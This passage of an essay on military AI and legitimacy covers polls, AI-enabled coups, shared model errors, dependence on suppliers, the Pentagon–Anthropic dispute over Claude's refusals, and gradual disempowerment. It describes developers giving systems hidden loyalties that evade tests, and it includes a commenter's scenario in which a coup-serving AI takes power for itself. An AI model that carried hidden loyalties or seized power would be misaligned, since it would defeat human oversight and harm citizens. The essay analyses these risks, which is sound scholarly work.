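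### What the public supports

Some governments might argue that military AI is legitimate because their citizens accept it. Jungherr and colleagues have the best recent evidence on what people think. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, one system supported a human decision, one acted with a human in the loop and one acted autonomously.

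People were not opposed to military AI in general, but they supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and their support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. The best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions showed lower support mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Perhaps they consider it too dangerous to leave to their country's rivals.

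The public's preference for human control is a good reason for governments to keep it. But respondents who approve of a system with a human in the loop probably imagine someone like the second officer, who catches seven in ten wrong recommendations, rather than the first, who catches one in ten. The survey therefore cannot show that people would accept the arrangement their army actually has. If opinions depend largely on everyday experience of AI, they may also reflect how well chatbots handle tasks such as planning holidays more than any view about war.

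Support would not prove legitimacy even if people were well informed, because a poll does not authorise anyone. It sets no limits and gives people no way to withdraw their approval. The survey also varied how lethal and how automated a system was, but not whether it was helping to fight a war or to start one. Each respondent also judged military AI from one side of any future conflict. People in both China and Taiwan took part, for example, and majorities in each could favour systems that the other has good reason to fear.

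## The dangers of concentrating these decisions

A ruler can turn military AI against the citizens whose taxes paid for it. People who tell pollsters they support military AI are probably thinking of a foreign enemy. Even a ruler who would never use it against citizens may give so many decisions to one model or supplier that a single fault or change in company policy affects them all.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

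Nobody can seize a country alone. A leader who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to surround it and clerks to pay the soldiers, and any of these people can refuse. When Wolfgang Kapp and a brigade of right-wing troops took Berlin in March 1920, civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. Four French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, but conscripts heard President Charles de Gaulle condemn them on the radio, and many would not follow their officers. In August 1991, the Soviet officials who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commandos refused.

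In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag lawmakers out. Many soldiers held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI could remove this check, because a leader doesn't have to persuade machines that do the work of soldiers and clerks. A head of government could have military systems built to obey him rather than the law. Someone else, perhaps at the company that trains the systems, could give them a hidden loyalty that tests miss. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to outplan everyone else.

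Suppose the president's successor wants to cancel an election and needs 500 officers to go along with it. If each officer has only a 1 per cent chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 per cent. If 500 copies of one model hold those posts and all respond to the order in the same way, the chance is 99 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the contrast is too sharp, and one refusal rarely stops a coup. But news of one refusal can encourage others, as the radio broadcast did in Algeria.

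Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence comes from cases where people refused orders, with mixed results. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of a Chinese army group, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, other officers took over, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Armies also carry out most coups themselves. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. In a country where generals keep overthrowing elected governments, machines that cannot plot might make democracy safer, provided they follow the constitution rather than whoever is giving the orders.

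Davidson and his co-authors propose securing that condition in advance. Developers and governments would agree to build systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and no single person would control the most capable systems. A system built this way could refuse where soldiers might give in, since it has no family to threaten. But on the night of Yoon's decree, it would have had only a few hours to decide whether a formally issued order was lawful, a question Korean judges spent months on. Unlike 500 officers, it could also be retrained beforehand, out of public view, by a leader who expected it to refuse.

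A commenter in the online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who takes power with AI has to trust it, because he can no longer easily use people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take the power for itself. The commenter allows that an AI that captured a country and handed it over to the plotter would have given some evidence of obedience.

### Five reviewers and one model

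The officers are a check on the leader because they make up their minds separately, and the review of a warning relies on the same thing. Suppose five reviewers judge whether an alarm is genuine, each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the president follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

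or 0.12 per cent. If all five take their answer from one model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 5 per cent of the time, although the president still sees five signatures. Even occasional sharing does a lot of damage. If the reviewers rely on the model for a fifth of the alarms and judge the rest independently, the majority's error rate is about 1.1 per cent, roughly nine times what it was.

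Agencies can cause this by making sensible choices. Suppose a new model errs only 3 per cent of the time. Any agency that adopts it improves its own record, but once all five have adopted it, the majority's error rate rises from 0.12 to 3 per cent. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result about hiring. Companies that all rank applicants with the same algorithm can end up with worse staff overall than if each had used its own less accurate method, even though each had good reason to adopt the algorithm.

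Buying models from different companies protects a ministry from shared mistakes less than it might hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study used mostly exam-style questions, so the rate for forecasts of war could be higher or lower.

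In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Most were very reliable, but in a million tests they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

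Rival states could also share errors. If the president and the neighbour's leader both consult models that overestimate the chance of a surprise attack, each will be warned that the other is about to strike. Each will then take precautions that further raise the estimate from the other's model.

A defender of the shared model could answer that five mediocre reviewers are a poor standard. A model that was wrong less than 0.12 per cent of the time would beat them even if everyone used it, and engineers who found a flaw could correct it for every agency at once. Human agencies also share errors, as they did when they relied on the same informant about Iraq's supposed germ-weapons laboratories. This argument is good for tasks such as identifying a type of ship, where testers can check thousands of answers, but much weaker for surprise attacks, which are too rare for anyone to test a model so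 thoroughly.

### Governments that depend on companies

Agencies that share a model also share its supplier, which can change the model or withdraw it. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that a few companies, most of them American, control the data, computing power, connections and skilled staff that AI requires, and increasingly its energy supply. This lets them coerce, influence or reward smaller states that are deciding whether to fight. By one estimate she cites, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the world's cloud computing market. Australia, her main example, reportedly had less than 1 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2022. In 2024 it agreed that Amazon would build the system that will store its top-secret military and intelligence data.

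Hammond-Errey's evidence that companies have this power is stronger than her evidence that they use it to affect decisions about war. She does not identify a state that went to war, or stayed out of one, because a company forced it to. She does report that Microsoft blocked the official email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies that it suspended services to the court itself. The case suggests that a supplier's home government may endanger a small state as much as the supplier does.

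Ukraine comes closest, although it was already at war. At least eighteen American technology companies offered it help after Russia's invasion in 2022, and its army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. According to the report, soldiers lost contact with one another, drones stopped sending pictures, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has acknowledged that, in a separate case, he refused Ukraine's request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

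Musk held no office, and the Ukrainians had nobody to appeal to when he refused, though someone who feared a wider war might be glad that he did. The Pentagon later signed a contract with SpaceX to supply the service, which made the arrangement more conventional, but Ukraine still depended on the company. In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front.

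### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's limits on the use of its model Claude, and became a test of how far a government may go to remove such limits. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

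After the talks failed, the Pentagon found another supplier. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which allowed the Pentagon to keep contractors from using Claude in their work for it. He relied on section 3252, a military procurement statute, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the declaration in two courts.

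In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. The court issued a permanent injunction.

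On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one. The majority did not require hostile intent because FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. They found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order. They acknowledged that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before such an order, but called this a harmless error. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

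Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence concerned refusals. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude stopped cooperating mid-operation, and the court found this reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. In mid-November Anthropic was challenging the ruling, and the FASCSA order remained in force.

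The Pentagon's concern was serious because Anthropic's directors, unlike an elected government, do not answer to voters for how the country fights. The president in the small country would not want her air defences to fail because a foreign company disapproved of her war. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, says more generally in Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* that powers once reserved to states are passing to companies without the usual checks and balances.

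Yet a leader planning a coup would find mass surveillance and autonomous weapons very useful. Davidson and his co-authors recommend something close to a model that declines some orders, but the court treated the possibility of such refusals as a security risk. Its reading of FASCSA could also apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Suppliers watching the case may decide not to ask for restrictions.

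Companies' promises were unreliable even before this. Erskine and Miller note that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping its ban on developing weapons, and that in February 2025 Google removed its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A company can abandon a limit as freely as it adopted one. A statutory limit would bind every supplier and the ministry, and voters could have it changed. But passing one would require a parliament willing to restrain its own government, and where one party controls both, a supplier may be the only one willing to refuse the government.

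Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose an engineering solution to the government's half of the problem. They note that a supplier can influence military decisions without meaning to, for example when an update changes which requests a model accepts, or when staff gradually adjust their habits to what the model does well. They want the state to own the software that assigns tasks, sets limits and keeps records, with commercial models as replaceable parts and a reduced mode for when no model is available. As a test, a ministry could ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

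The test is useful, and any defence ministry could apply it now. But Wei and Shu report no trial of their design, and they withhold its inner workings as trade secrets even though they propose it as a way to free governments from opaque suppliers. The design does protect the state from the company, but the ministry would own the rules on what the system refuses to do, so citizens would have no protection from the state.

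### Guarding an order against its own citizens

A parliament might install a program to detect plots against the constitution. Its designers would have to specify what counts as a plot, and several movements that people now honour would have fit the description. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King because it suspected communist influence on him. A classifier trained on the bureau's files would have learned to flag people like him.

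Constitutions can protect injustice too. In March 1861 the American Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. If enough states had ratified it, a program that reliably protected the constitution would have protected slavery, and a program can apply the same standard for a century. Human guards would have had the same duty, but they could have changed their minds, deserted or died, and their replacements would have grown up with different ideas.

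In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower kind of entrenchment that requires no plot and no single system in charge. They argue that states and economies have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, governments have less to lose by ignoring the public. A government or company that keeps people involved in its decisions may fall behind one that doesn't, so even leaders who dislike the trend feel pressure to follow it. Changes in the economy, the state and the culture could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that employ few people could lobby for laws that suit them and use persuasive AI to make those laws popular. Elections might continue while voters' choices had less and less effect, until people could no longer regain control.

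The part about soldiers has some historical support. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam, and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Many governments that live on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and Costa Rica has not needed soldiers since 1948. Institutions built when the state needed its people can apparently outlast that need, at least for several decades. But both countries still need workers, so neither shows what happens when a state stops needing them as well.

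Critics of the argument ask why people with obedient AI systems would let this happen. A voter could have a program read every bill and warn her when one would reduce her influence, and voters who still controlled parliament could tax the machines and share the proceeds. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues depends on competition being so strong that people who see the danger cannot act together against it. Carbon emissions kept rising in roughly this way for decades after governments had recognised the problem, although governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The theory also has no deadline after which it could be judged wrong. Its claim about armed force is easier to track, because researchers can count how many people a government needs to hold its capital against a crowd.

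### The case for central control

Leaving power divided also puts people in danger. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another, and states are still in that position. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the two countries then built tens of thousands of warheads. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if a future technology made it easy for small groups to destroy cities, only extremely effective policing and some form of global government could prevent that destruction. A central system that monitored every arsenal and blocked every first strike might save more lives than any arrangement of checks inside a single country.

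An AI system might also restrain a reckless leader. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary in 1974, later said that in Richard Nixon's last days as president he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to do this. A system that a legislature had authorised in advance to delay such orders would have a stronger claim to legitimacy than a minister acting on his own.

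A limited kind of central control already exists. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code from higher command. Such a lock would have stopped the colonel who bombed the neighbour on his own authority. But it can only prevent force. A central system that could also order force would be much more valuable to anyone who captured it.

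How much that matters depends on whether people could get rid of whoever captured it. Suppose central control ended war but had a 1 in 200 chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands. The chance of this happening within a century is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Suppose that under central control a tyrant took power after 200 years on average, and people could remove the tyrant after ten more. They would live under tyranny about 5 per cent of the time, which many would accept to be rid of war. If the system made the tyrant impossible to remove, the first tyranny would be permanent. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend much on them. A defender of central control therefore has to show that people could still leave the arrangement, and a system strong enough to stop every war would probably be strong enough to stop them from leaving.

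### Comparing the remedies

Governments can reduce these dangers in several ways, and each works better against some than others:

| Remedy | Helps most with | Does little about | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | Loss of refusal | Shared error, if every approver consults one model | Delay |
| Several independent systems | Shared error, dependence on one supplier | A leader who controls all of them | Money, and conflicting advice |
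| Expiry dates | Entrenchment | A sudden seizure of power between renewals | Parliament's time |
| Power to return to human decision | Dependence, entrenchment | Errors that nobody notices | Staff who train for work they rarely do |

Under divided authority, for instance, nobody could change a military model's instructions without the consent of the ministry, a judge, and a committee that included opposition members. This would restore some of the protection that the 500 officers provided. It would fail if one party controlled all three approvers, which is easier than controlling 500 officers.

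Engineers have long used several systems to guard against shared error. The American space shuttle carried five flight computers. Four ran the same software, and the fifth ran a backup written by a separate team in case all four failed together. Given Knight and Leveson's result, a ministry should not expect separate teams to be enough. It would do better to vary the sensors and data as well, and to keep one group of analysts who never see a model's estimate. A small country could probably afford two suppliers and twenty analysts, though not five national models.

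Expiry dates on military powers are an old response to the fear of armies. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Britain's law on military discipline still lapses unless Parliament renews it. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Legislators usually renew such laws with little argument, but the power ends if they do nothing. In 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks without setting an expiry date, so the power continues until Congress acts to end it. Four presidents have since relied on it, sometimes against groups that did not exist in 2001.

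People can take decisions back from AI systems only if they stay in practice at making them. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A defence ministry could run one exercise in five without its AI systems. Decisions in those exercises would be slower and perhaps worse, but the ministry would learn whether its staff could still make them.

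Someone must be able to turn an AI system off, and a leader could abuse that power. If a president planning a coup could alone turn off a system that refuses unlawful orders, he would do so first. Parliament could make force easier to stop than to start by letting any one of three officials suspend an automated weapon but requiring all three to activate it or remove its limits. If each official can be reached 90 per cent of the time, at least one is available to suspend the weapon 99.9 per cent of the time, but all three are available to activate it only 73 per cent of the time. But a hostile neighbour would need to bribe only one official to have the weapon suspended. If each had a 2 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is about 6 per cent.
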